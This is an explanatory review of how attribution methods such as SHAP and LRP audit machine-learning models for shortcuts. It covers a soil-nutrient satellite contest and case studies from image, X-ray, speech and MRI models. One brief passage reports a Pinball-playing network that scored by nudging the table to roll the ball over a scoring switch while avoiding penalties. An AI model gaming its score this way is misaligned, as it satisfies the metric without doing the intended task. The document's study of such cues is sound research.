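The choice of SHAP method also matters because the features are correlated. Zaigrajew and colleagues define the value function by the conditional average and mention TreeSHAP as an efficient option for trees, but they do not report which form of TreeSHAP they used. The path-dependent form can divide credit between near-duplicate features differently for two trees that compute the same function, as in the two-tree example in the previous section. The list of top features may therefore depend partly on the software settings.

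In the dependence plot for the most influential feature in a phosphorus model, the attribution peaked at a feature value of about 2 and then levelled off. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the model makes limited use of even its best feature. The attribution could equally have levelled off because phosphorus stops changing with the feature above that value, or because few training fields have higher values. A forest's output is always flat beyond the last value at which one of its trees splits.

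For a less influential feature, the paper reports a few fields with attributions far from the rest and concludes that the model had memorised specific outliers. This is a claim about how the model came to make its predictions, but the evidence is a plot of its output, and a rare but real relationship between the feature and phosphorus would look the same. Two tests could help tell these explanations apart, but the paper reports neither. One would be to remove the unusual fields from the training set, retrain the model and see whether predictions for similar test fields get better or worse. The other would be to check whether the feature helps on training fields but not on test fields.

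### Grouping by band and by transformation

A list of individual features such as "third-order gradient at 620 nanometres" is hard to interpret, so Zaigrajew and colleagues plotted the grouped Shapley values in a grid. The horizontal axis shows wavelengths, the vertical axis shows transformations (such as average reflectance, gradients and wavelets), and each cell shows the summed attribution. They present this plot as one of the paper's contributions, and it would suit any model whose features come from a known set of bands.

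The grid showed that important features were scattered across the spectrum. When the features were grouped by transformation alone, the gradients had by far the most influence, and most of the other transformations contributed little. Models that included spatial features relied more on those.

A soil expert could use the grid to check whether the model relies on plausible parts of the spectrum. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not compare it with known signatures of the four soil properties, which would not have been easy. Nalepa and colleagues list wavelengths associated with potassium and with acidity, but note that magnesium may have no clear signature between 400 and 900 nanometres. The other teams' analyses give little guidance. The third-placed team found correlations close to zero between every soil property and every band. The runner-up found that reflectance correlated most strongly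 with magnesium and most weakly with potassium, where the correlation was close to zero in every band. Yet EagleEyes improved most over the constant predictor on potassium. The model may be combining bands in a way that simple correlations miss, or it may be detecting some other feature of a field that happens to correlate with its potassium content.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also say that the models' reliance on spatial features underlines how critical those features are to performance. Their own error figures don't support this. Adding the spatial features to the 150-band version reduced the MAE by about 1% for the three nutrients and about 0.5% for pH. Adding them to the 192-band version slightly raised the MAE for magnesium and left it unchanged for pH. Attributions measure only how much a model relies on a feature, and a model can rely heavily on a feature that another could easily replace.

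### The attempt to explain large errors

Zaigrajew and colleagues then looked for features that might be responsible for the worst mistakes. In all four versions, they compared the attributions for fields whose values the model had greatly overestimated, fields it had greatly underestimated, and fields it had predicted almost perfectly.

The same features appeared in all three groups, in different orders. Studying individual fields did not help either, because nothing learned from one field applied to the model in general or to the data. This negative result is in an appendix to the paper.

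It is less surprising given the narrow range of predictions. If a field has exceptionally high phosphorus and the model predicts a value near the average, the attributions explain the near-average prediction. The error comes from whatever the model failed to detect, which has no attribution. Attributing the error itself to the features, as Lundberg and colleagues did for hospital procedures, would at least have shown which features made the predictions worse. But if the images contain no sign of the extra phosphorus, no attribution method can find it.

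### The pruning table

Finally, Zaigrajew and colleagues used the importance charts and beeswarm plots to choose a few features for each version and trained new models on only those. The table gives the MAE on the test fields before and after pruning. The pruned phosphorus figure in the last row is calculated from the reported 4% increase.

| Version | Features | Phosphorus | Potassium | Magnesium | pH |
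|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bands | 1,200 → 3 | 22.6 → 23.3 (+3%) | 48.4 → 48.7 (+1%) | 31.3 → 32.6 (+4%) | 0.206 → 0.213 (+4%) |
| 192 bands | 1,490 → 3 | 22.5 → 22.7 (+1%) | 48.5 → 48.5 (0%) | 30.9 → 32.5 (+5%) | 0.204 → 0.214 (+5%) |
| 150 bands, spatial | 2,400 → 5 | 22.4 → 23.0 (+3%) | 47.8 → 48.9 (+2%) | 31.0 → 32.5 (+5%) | 0.205 → 0.212 (+3%) |
| 192 bands, spatial | 3,026 → 6 | 22.3 → about 23.2 (+4%) | 47.8 → 50.1 (+5%) | 31.1 → 32.4 (+4%) | 0.204 → 0.209 (+2%) |

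The paper's abstract gives the share of features used as 1%, but the true share is 0.20% to 0.25%. Performance fell by 4% or 5% for magnesium in every version, and by 0% to 5% for potassium. The versions with spatial features needed more features and were harder to prune, which Zaigrajew and colleagues had expected because importance was spread more evenly in them. They describe the pruned models as performing similarly to the originals, citing a two-sample t-test.

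This is the audit's firmest result because it rests on the measured errors of new models rather than on the reading of a plot. A forest trained on three to six well-chosen features does nearly as well as one trained on all of them, which is useful for a satellite with limited computing power.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also say the result confirms their hypothesis that the models depend on a limited set of features. But the pruned models are new, and the original forest may still have used hundreds of other features. The table also doesn't show that SHAP was needed to find the right features. Because the features overlap so much, many other sets of three might have done as well, and the paper doesn't compare SHAP's selection with features chosen at random or by a score that takes less compute, such as gain.

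The saving on board may also be smaller than it appears from the feature counts, because a single feature can require many bands. A gradient needs only a few neighbouring bands, but a Fourier feature is calculated from the whole curve, so the satellite would still have to record and average every band. The paper also gives one number of retained features per version without specifying whether the four soil models share the same features. If they don't, a version listed with 3 features could need as many as 12.

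### A possible shortcut: the farm

Zaigrajew and colleagues did not identify a spurious cue like the yellow lamp in the apple plant or the questioner's head in Pfungst's experiments, although they describe their method as uncovering the model's "failures and biases". Their audit describes how widely the model's reliance is spread across its input features and where its errors are largest. It does not establish whether the few features the model relies on most measure soil chemistry.

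All the fields belonged to three farmers, but the organisers kept this from the teams during the contest. Nalepa and colleagues later separated EagleEyes' test errors by farmer and found that the distributions differed significantly. They suggest that the farmers may have cultivated their land differently or followed slightly different sampling procedures, and that specialised models for different types of land or cultivation might do better.

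The organisers balanced the training and test sets by soil values, but they don't mention separating them by farmer. If each farmer's fields are in both sets, a model could score well by identifying the farm from its ploughing or general soil colour and predicting that farm's average. This shortcut would fail on a farm outside the dataset.

EagleEyes' MSE on phosphorus was 143 lower than the constant predictor's. Modest differences between the farms would be enough to produce an advantage of that size. For example, if the three farms had equal numbers of fields and average phosphorus values of 55, 70 and 85 (invented figures), a model that only identified the farm and predicted its average would have an MSE 150 lower than the constant predictor's.

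The differences in error are only weak evidence that this happened, because they could arise if one farm has more varied soil than another. A model that had learned each farm's average perfectly would make errors centred on zero at all three farms, so predictions that were consistently too high at one farm would be evidence against the idea. The spatial features might also allow the same shortcut. In a uniform field, the largest singular value equals the brightness multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels. Unless the team's cropping removed differences in size, these features would therefore depend on field size, which may differ between farms.

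The direct test is to train on two farms and predict soil values on the third. An easier one is to replace the constant predictor with each farm's average and see how much of the winner's advantage remains. Neither paper reports either test. Outsiders can't easily run them, because the organisers have never published the soil values of the test fields.

### HYPERVIEW2

In 2025 the organisers held a second contest in which auditing was part of the task. All seven people who wrote the 2024 audit were among its chairs and co-chairs, according to ESA Φ-lab's *EASi Workshop // HYPERVIEW2*, the web page of the workshop that hosted it. (Φ-lab is a research division of the European Space Agency.)

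The teams had to estimate six elements in the topsoil: boron, copper, zinc, iron, sulphur and manganese. The official description, ESA Φ-lab's *HYPERVIEW 2*, lists 1,876 training fields and 1,888 test fields. For each field, the teams received two satellite images, one with 13 bands from Sentinel-2 and one with 230 bands from the Italian satellite PRISMA. Aerial images with 430 bands were available only for the training fields, so a model that depended on them would not have worked on the test fields. The accuracy score was calculated as before, but averaged over six elements instead of four.

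The audit came in the second stage, which worked as follows.

1. On 14 July 2025, the organisers took the current accuracy ranking and selected up to five leading models.
2. They asked the top ten teams for their code and checked that they could reproduce the results.
3. On 2 September, they were due to release the selected models to all the teams.
4. Each team had until 12 October to "red-team" those models and its own best one, and to submit a report.
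5. The organisers graded the reports with a questionnaire of up to ten questions and averaged the marks.
6. Each team's final rank was the average of its positions for accuracy and for explanation.

The last rule makes the audit matter to the final ranking. A team that came first for accuracy and ninth for explanation would average 5 and lose to a team that came fourth in both. The organisers had planned to release the models on 28 July and collect the reports on 14 September, but both dates moved, and the teams had 40 days instead of 48 to study up to six models.

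ESA Φ-lab published four sample questions from the questionnaire:

- Does the report present its techniques in enough detail for others to reproduce them? (0, 1 or 2 points)
- Did the team apply them in an unbiased way? (0 or 2)
- Are the explanations unbiased and correctly interpreted? (0, 1 or 2)
- How novel are the methods? (0, 1 or 2)

The third question addresses the main weakness of the 2024 audit, where several interpretations went beyond what the plots showed. But a judge can answer it reliably only by knowing what the model does, which the audit is supposed to find out. None of the four questions covers whether the team found a fault, or whether it confirmed an explanation by changing the inputs and checking the result. Novelty earns as many points as reproducibility, although a familiar method that exposes a shortcut is more useful to a satellite operator than a new one that doesn't.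 The organisers said the list was not exhaustive, so the full questionnaire may have covered those topics.

Several teams in the contest examined the same models independently, so their reports could show how far auditors agree, which a single audit cannot. If five teams named the same few bands as decisive, that would be better evidence than one team's chart, unless they had all used the same method with the same settings.

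The workshop took place in Bologna in October 2025. Poznan University of Technology's *EASi Workshop at ECAI-2025*, an account by a co-organiser, describes the contest but does not name the winners, and the public leaderboard on ESA Φ-lab's site is empty. According to Wordery's listing for the proceedings, *Explainable AI in Space* (2026), eight papers were chosen from ten submissions. The organisers had promised to invite the best teams to write a joint journal article about the contest, like the one that followed the first HYPERVIEW.

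## Which shortcuts have audits found in other high-scoring models?

The audit of the HYPERVIEW winner did not establish whether the model used a shortcut. Audits of other models have traced good scores to copyright tags, image borders and background noise. The evidence is stronger where auditors changed the cue and the model's answer changed than where they only saw the cue on a heatmap.

### A copyright tag on horse photographs

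*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs for recognising 20 classes of object. One was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the texture of many small patches and feeds the summary to a linear model.

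The score was average precision, which is 100% if a model ranks every picture of an object above every picture without it. Over all 20 classes, the neural network averaged 72.1% and the Fisher vector model 60.0%. The gap was wider on sheep, at 74.0% against 49.6%, but the two models almost tied on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw heatmaps of the image regions each model relied on. The neural network relied on the horse, while the Fisher vector model relied almost entirely on the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had one. Nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade, according to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

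Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the cue by removing it and by adding it, much as Pfungst had done with the horse's questioners. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

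The model's design helps explain why it learned the tag. It computes separate features for the whole picture and for seven parts, so when a tag always appears in the same corner, one set of features mostly reflects that tag. But the tag cannot account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those came from riding competitions, and the heatmaps suggest that the model recognised them partly by the hurdles.

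The Fisher vector model used a similar shortcut for boats. It scored 70.9% on them, but most of the relevance for its boat predictions was on the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as an aeroplane.

### Finding such cues by clustering heatmaps

Someone had to look at the right heatmap to find the tag, but a person cannot study thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, the clustering tool that Delzer and Bender later used.

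1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups from the similarities between pairs.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces. A jump indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the few groups that result.

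The Fisher vector model's horse pictures fell into four groups according to where the relevance lay. In one group it lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The tool also found a fault in the neural network, until then the sound model in the comparison. In 2015 Bach and colleagues had concluded that such networks rely on the object rather than its surroundings. But the heatmaps for aeroplanes, on which the network scored 88.1%, fell into very distinct groups, and one group showed relevance along the edges of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually produces plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use. Changing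 the fill method strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this cue. The developers had added it while preparing the images, so an auditor who checked only the original photographs would not have found it.

A third example is a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. Recordings of its games showed that it instead nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch, always gently enough to avoid a penalty. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the task. The trick works in every copy of the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon end the round.

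### When the auditor cannot see inside the model

LRP requires a network's weights, which a company may not share. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) developed an audit for someone who has the training data but can only send images to the model and read its answers. They tested it on a network that decides whether a street photograph contains a car. The network was right on 97.5% of the test images.

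Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a second model on the same task, a BagNet, which scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. Its heatmap therefore shows the actual calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards. The BagNet reached 97.0%. They then picked out patches that ranked in the top 1% as evidence for a car but, according to the dataset's outlines, contained no part of one. These patches showed things like rubbish bins, kerbs and bits of buildings.

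The BagNet and the original network may make different mistakes, so they tested each patch on the original network. They took a photograph that had no car and that at least one of the two models had classified correctly, copied the suspicious patch to each position on a grid in the same photograph, and checked each time whether the original network now classified it as "car". The patches had a significant influence on the network. The method can miss a shortcut that involves the layout of the whole scene, because a BagNet processes only one patch at a time.

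### Chest X-rays without lungs

Rosenzweig and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that models detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific cues outside the lungs. One of these cues was the text markers that identify the left and right sides of the body, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025).

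If a model relies on cues outside the lungs, it should still work when the lungs are hidden. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested this for five other conditions, using 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest dataset. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

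A model trained on complete X-rays scored as follows for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| What the test images showed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The third row suggests that the apparent shortcut in the first two rows has a partly innocent explanation. The fluid collects around the lungs, so a tight outline may exclude it, while a rectangle would include it. Blacking out the lungs along their outline also leaves a hole whose shape may itself indicate disease.

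A stricter test avoids most of this. Sourget and colleagues blacked out the whole rectangle and trained new models on what was left, mostly shoulders, neck and the image edges. These models still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the remaining areas contain a lot of information about the diagnosis. The original model may not have used that information, though, because its images also included the lungs.

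Sourget and colleagues also tested whether a doctor could use the same information, by asking a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. In those with the lungs or the rectangle removed, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The resident also had difficulty with the complete X-rays, partly because nobody had said from which side each one was taken, so the comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage.

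SHAP maps showed that the model gave weight to pacemakers, as well as to the heart itself, when detecting enlarged hearts. People with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, but a pacemaker does not enlarge the heart. In the images without lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the border, and Sourget and colleagues could see no reason why the model would use them. The maps therefore could not identify the cue that removing the lungs had shown to exist.

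### An eye model that looked at the right place

Sourget and colleagues applied the same tests to glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They used 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu dataset. Models newly trained without the disc scored only 0.58, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle around the disc was removed. A model given only the disc scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for one given complete photographs. An auditor would hope for this result, because it suggests that the models relied on the region doctors use.

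Sourget and colleagues then tested whether the models used the right property of the disc. To detect glaucoma, doctors look at the size of the hollow in the disc relative to the whole disc, because the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one group of photographs, the model trained on discs separated the two groups perfectly, so it evidently responded to size.

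This model was trained on cut-out discs, where the black surround makes the disc's size obvious, so the model trained on complete photographs may behave differently. That model's SHAP map highlighted the disc, but it would have done so whether the model was measuring the hollow or the whole disc.

### Brain scans reduced to silhouettes

In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that skull-stripping could introduce a shortcut into networks trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Researchers often use skull-stripping software before training to erase the skull from the scans and leave only the brain, which creates a sharp artificial edge.

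The team took 990 MRI scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept all the scans of any one person in the same part of the split. They also made black-and-white versions, in which every point brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. This removes the differences in shade between grey and white matter, which can change in Alzheimer's disease. They trained each version up to 30 times, with different splits and starting weights. The average accuracies were:

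| Version of the scan | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original shades | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points, and then removing all the shading lowered it by 0 to 3.5 points. In the LRP heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans, relevance lay mainly along the boundary of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect.

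The experiment shows that the network does not need the shading. Calling the outline a shortcut is harder to justify, because the outline contains real evidence of disease: Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. The outline could still be a shortcut if the skull-stripping software leaves different edges on patients' scans than on healthy people's. But the network also reached 78.0% on scans that had never been through the software, once a high threshold had given them sharp edges. That result fits a simpler explanation, that any sharp edge makes the brain's shape easier to learn. The researchers had also tuned the network on skull-stripped scans, which may have given those scans an advantage. Stripping the test scans with different software would help to separate these explanations.

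### Diagnosing speech disorders from silence

A voice recording also captures the room and the microphone. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which models recognised Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings. It extends the test to five other datasets. Software marked the parts without speech, and the same type of classifier learned from either the full recordings or the silences. Another version of the test reduced background noise first.

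The table gives the range of scores across three ways of computing features. The score is weighted F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Dataset and task | Full recording | Silence only | Silence, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
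| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

The paper's summary is that silence frequently matched or beat the full recording. The datasets differ more than that suggests.

NeuroVoz is the most convincing case. Its 112 speakers are split almost evenly between patients and healthy people, so a program that always gave the same answer would score about 0.35. Classifiers given only the silent parts of the recordings scored nearly twice that, and reducing the noise lowered the score with all three feature sets. Some of the information was therefore in the background noise, even though the protocol called for recording everyone in the same room with the same equipment.

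The depression result is much weaker. About 76% of the participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The silence-only classifier barely exceeded this on two of the three feature sets. On one of those two, the classifier trained on full recordings did no better, but the matching scores mean little because neither classifier had learned much.

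TORGO's silence scores are the highest of the four diagnostic tasks, but it has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. In the MDVR-KCL recordings, silence did far worse than speech, and signs of the shortcut appeared only after noise reduction with one set of features. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, and its classifier identified where each recording was made. This confirms that silence can reveal the recording location, but not that any diagnostic model has used that information.

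The "silences" may contain breathing or weak, slurred speech as well as room noise, because the software counted a passage as speech only if it was fairly confident. Such breathing or speech would be legitimate evidence of a disorder that affects the speech muscles.

Shapley values for TORGO identified loudness as an important cue. Loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings, so the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same overall level. The classifier then relied on other features but scored about the same as before on full recordings (0.83), and it still reached 0.92 on silence alone. Loudness was therefore either not the important cue or only one of several interchangeable ones.

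### Which scans does a tumour model use?

Doctors usually examine a brain tumour on several kinds of MRI scan, called contrasts, because each shows different tissue. Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues, in *Here Comes the Explanation* (2025), treated each contrast as one player in a Shapley calculation. Four contrasts form only 16 possible sets, so the researchers could compute the values exactly, in one or two minutes per patient.

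The analysis attributed the model's Dice score, rather than its prediction, to the input contrasts. Dice measures how much the model's tumour outline overlaps with the experts' outline. Each contrast's value is its average contribution to that score, and this value also depends on what the analyst substitutes for a missing contrast.

The researchers trained four standard models on scans of 1,351 patients from the 2024 edition of BraTS, a brain tumour contest. U-Net, a convolutional network, scored 78.79%, and Swin-UNETR, a transformer, scored 78.62%. Although their scores were close, the two models used the types of scan differently. Both gained most from the scan taken after an injection of contrast agent and the scan that suppresses the signal from fluid. But Swin-UNETR gained more than U-Net from the plain scan taken without the agent, by 0.02 to 0.16 on the Dice scale depending on the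 training split.

Ren and colleagues describe U-Net as biased towards its two main contrasts. This is a preference and not yet a shortcut, because doctors would, they say, expect the same two contrasts to matter. One outlines the active tumour and the other shows the swelling around it.

They illustrate the supposed bias with one patient for whom U-Net confused the core of the tumour with the swelling. In that patient, U-Net's two favoured contrasts had values of only 0.01 and 0.08, while the plain scan had 0.12. These values can't confirm the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because a contrast that the model relies on heavily but misreads adds little to the score. A more direct test would be to alter one contrast in such patients and see where the outline moves.

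### Scoring a suspected shortcut across a dataset

Most of these audits end with a person judging heatmaps. OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, replaces that judgement with a number. It compares three models to test whether a model relies on a named attribute, such as a person's sex.

1. Take the model under audit, train a second one for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced, and train a third to predict the attribute itself.
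2. Compute a heatmap from each model for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance in each heatmap, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Calculate how closely the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's, after subtracting what the balanced model's ranking can explain. This is a partial correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.
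5. Map the regions that contribute most to the correlation.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on shortcuts they had created. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. Answering "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right 99.5% of the time on data with this mix. On a balanced test set, the network's accuracy in its worst group was 21%. OSCAR gave a partial correlation of 0.96, and the map highlighted the lower part of the face instead of the hair. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell and eventually became negative.

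The study also tried a simpler, common test, which checks whether sex can be read from the network's internal values. The AUC was 0.98, but it was 0.97 for the balanced model, which did far better in its worst group. The test could not tell the two models apart because a network can contain information about sex without using it to decide hair colour.

Achara and colleagues tested the map by using it to weaken the suspect regions inside the trained network and strengthen the others. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. With a second type of network, accuracy rose only from 17% to 38%. For a similar shortcut in chest X-rays, where the patient's sex predicted pleural effusion, accuracy went from 26% to 30% with one network and from 35% to 33% with the other. The signs of sex in an X-ray are probably spread over much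 of the image, which would leave no small region to weaken.

OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced model, and aligned images. It could not have discovered the copyright tag, because nobody knew there was a tag to label.

### What attribution adds when removal is possible

In several of these cases, the auditors already suspected a shortcut and could test for it without attribution. Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs, and the speech researchers cut out the speech. In an even simpler example, Lotfinia and colleagues tested a text-only model, which beat two systems that also received the X-ray. A heatmap of those two systems would still have highlighted some part of the X-ray, and a reader could easily have concluded that they were using the image.

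Attribution can also miss a very simple fault. For the system in that study that always answered yes, the Shapley values for the answer would be zero for every input, so an auditor would learn more from counting the answers.

Attribution was most useful when nobody already suspected a shortcut. Without a heatmap, no one would have thought to cover the bottom left corner of horse pictures or change how the border was filled around aeroplanes. Attribution can also narrow down a broad result, as it did for the pacemakers but not for the images without lungs. The loudness result shows that any shortcut attribution points to still needs to be tested.

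### How strong is the evidence?

The cases fall into four groups according to the strongest evidence for each cue.

| Strongest evidence | Cues |
|---|---|
| Attribution only | Hurdles in horse pictures; pacemakers; U-Net's preference for two contrasts |
| Changing the input or the workings of a trained model | Copyright tag; filled borders; patches of street scenes; facial features in the hair-colour model |
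| Training a new model on the remaining input | X-rays without lungs; silent recordings; silhouettes of brains |
| Specific to the source of the data | Cues outside the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays |

The last group, tests on data from elsewhere, is the smallest, although failing such tests is part of what makes a cue a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues tested their models on 22,004 chest X-rays from another collection. For pleural effusion, the model trained on complete images scored 0.72, compared with at least 0.85 on PadChest. The models trained on images with the rectangle around the lungs removed fell to between 0.52 and 0.58 on the five conditions, close to guessing.

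That would be expected if the cues were specific to PadChest. But models trained only on the lungs also did badly, scoring between 0.53 and 0.60. All the models were tested on complete X-rays, and those trained on masked images had never seen any, so the unfamiliar format could explain much of the drop. Even the complete-image model's decline has other possible causes, such as different patients or labelling rules. To attribute the drop to a particular cue, an auditor would have to change that cue in the new images and see whether the lost accuracy returned.

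## How does removing inputs test an explanation?

The usual way to check an attribution is to remove inputs. The auditors in the previous section did this either by editing a trained model's inputs or by training a new model on the remaining ones. The two tests measure different things and can give opposite results for the same input.

### Three questions and their tests

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
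| Does this trained model use the input? | Fixed-model removal: hide the input from the trained model and measure the change in its output or error |
| Is a subset of the inputs enough for the task? | Train a new model on that subset only |
| Is the input needed for the task? | Removal with retraining: delete the input from the training and test data, train a new model on the rest and measure its error |

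Suppose a quantity z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and two instruments measure it. Their readings, a and b, are each z plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The constant predictor always outputs 0, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 1. A developer builds the model 0.8a, which shrinks the first reading a little to allow for the noise and has an MSE of 0.2.

One auditor hides a by replacing it with its mean. The model then outputs 0 every time, and its MSE rises to 1.0. Another auditor deletes a from the data and trains a new model on b alone. The new model outputs 0.8b, and its MSE is 0.2, the same as the original model's before a was hidden.

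Both results are right. The developer's model depends entirely on a, its only input, but the task can be done without a because b contains equally good information. If the first instrument broke, the developer's model would be useless, but a replacement trained on b would work just as well.

Whether a subset of inputs is enough depends on what you compare it with. The reading a alone is enough to match the developer's model. But a model that uses both instruments, (4/9)(a + b), has an MSE of 0.11, which neither reading can match on its own. Hiding a from this model raises the MSE to 0.36, while retraining on b alone raises it only to 0.2. The existing model does worse because it still multiplies b by 4/9, when 0.8 would now be better.

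The result of hiding an input also depends on what the auditor puts in its place. If the auditor shuffles a among the examples, as in permutation importance, the MSE of the model 0.8a rises to 1.8. This is worse than the constant predictor's MSE because the model now bases each answer on an unrelated reading.

The pruning of the HYPERVIEW winner was a test of whether a subset is enough, so it left the other two questions open.

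### Deletion and insertion curves

An auditor can test a whole ranking of inputs by drawing a deletion curve or an insertion curve. For a deletion curve, the auditor removes the inputs a few at a time, from most to least important, and plots the model's accuracy after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve falls early. For an insertion curve, the auditor starts with a blank input and restores the most important parts first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early. The area under either curve gives a single score.

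Many papers call two orders of removal "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". Removing the least relevant inputs first gives the insertion curve in reverse, because in both cases the inputs present at each point are the highest-ranked ones.

These curves are still common because they require no training and so take little compute. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) tests attributions by setting the top 5% to 30% of a model's input units to zero, with a random ranking as a control. The paper's own model lost more accuracy than a standard transformer did, and according to the paper, researchers read this pattern as a sign of more faithful attributions. It could also mean that the new model is more sensitive to zeroed inputs, whichever ones are chosen. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses under the random ranking would separate these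 explanations.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A photograph with most of its pixels painted grey looks unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it regardless of which pixels were removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The missing information therefore accounts for at most 13 points of the 76-point drop. The rest came from showing the original network a kind of picture it had never seen.

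Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows.

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Do this five times to check that the result is stable.
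4. Compare the accuracy with that for a random ranking and for an edge filter, which ranks pixels by contrast and ignores the model.

If the attributions are good, the new network should do badly. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keep and retrain, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels. In that test, a good ranking should preserve accuracy. The study covered 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs, which required about 2,700 networks. The table gives some of the results on ImageNet.

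| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The last two methods add random noise to the picture 15 times and compute the gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

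Hooker and colleagues drew their conclusions from the removal column, where integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking and the two noise-based methods did far better. The results nearly reverse in the other column, where the network kept the top pixels. Integrated gradients beat the random ranking there, and VarGrad fell ten points short of it. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels to be the easier and less informative test, because most methods score alike on it. Pruning a model down to its best features also tests an explanation by keeping inputs.

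Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the answer. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the removals reached the useful features.

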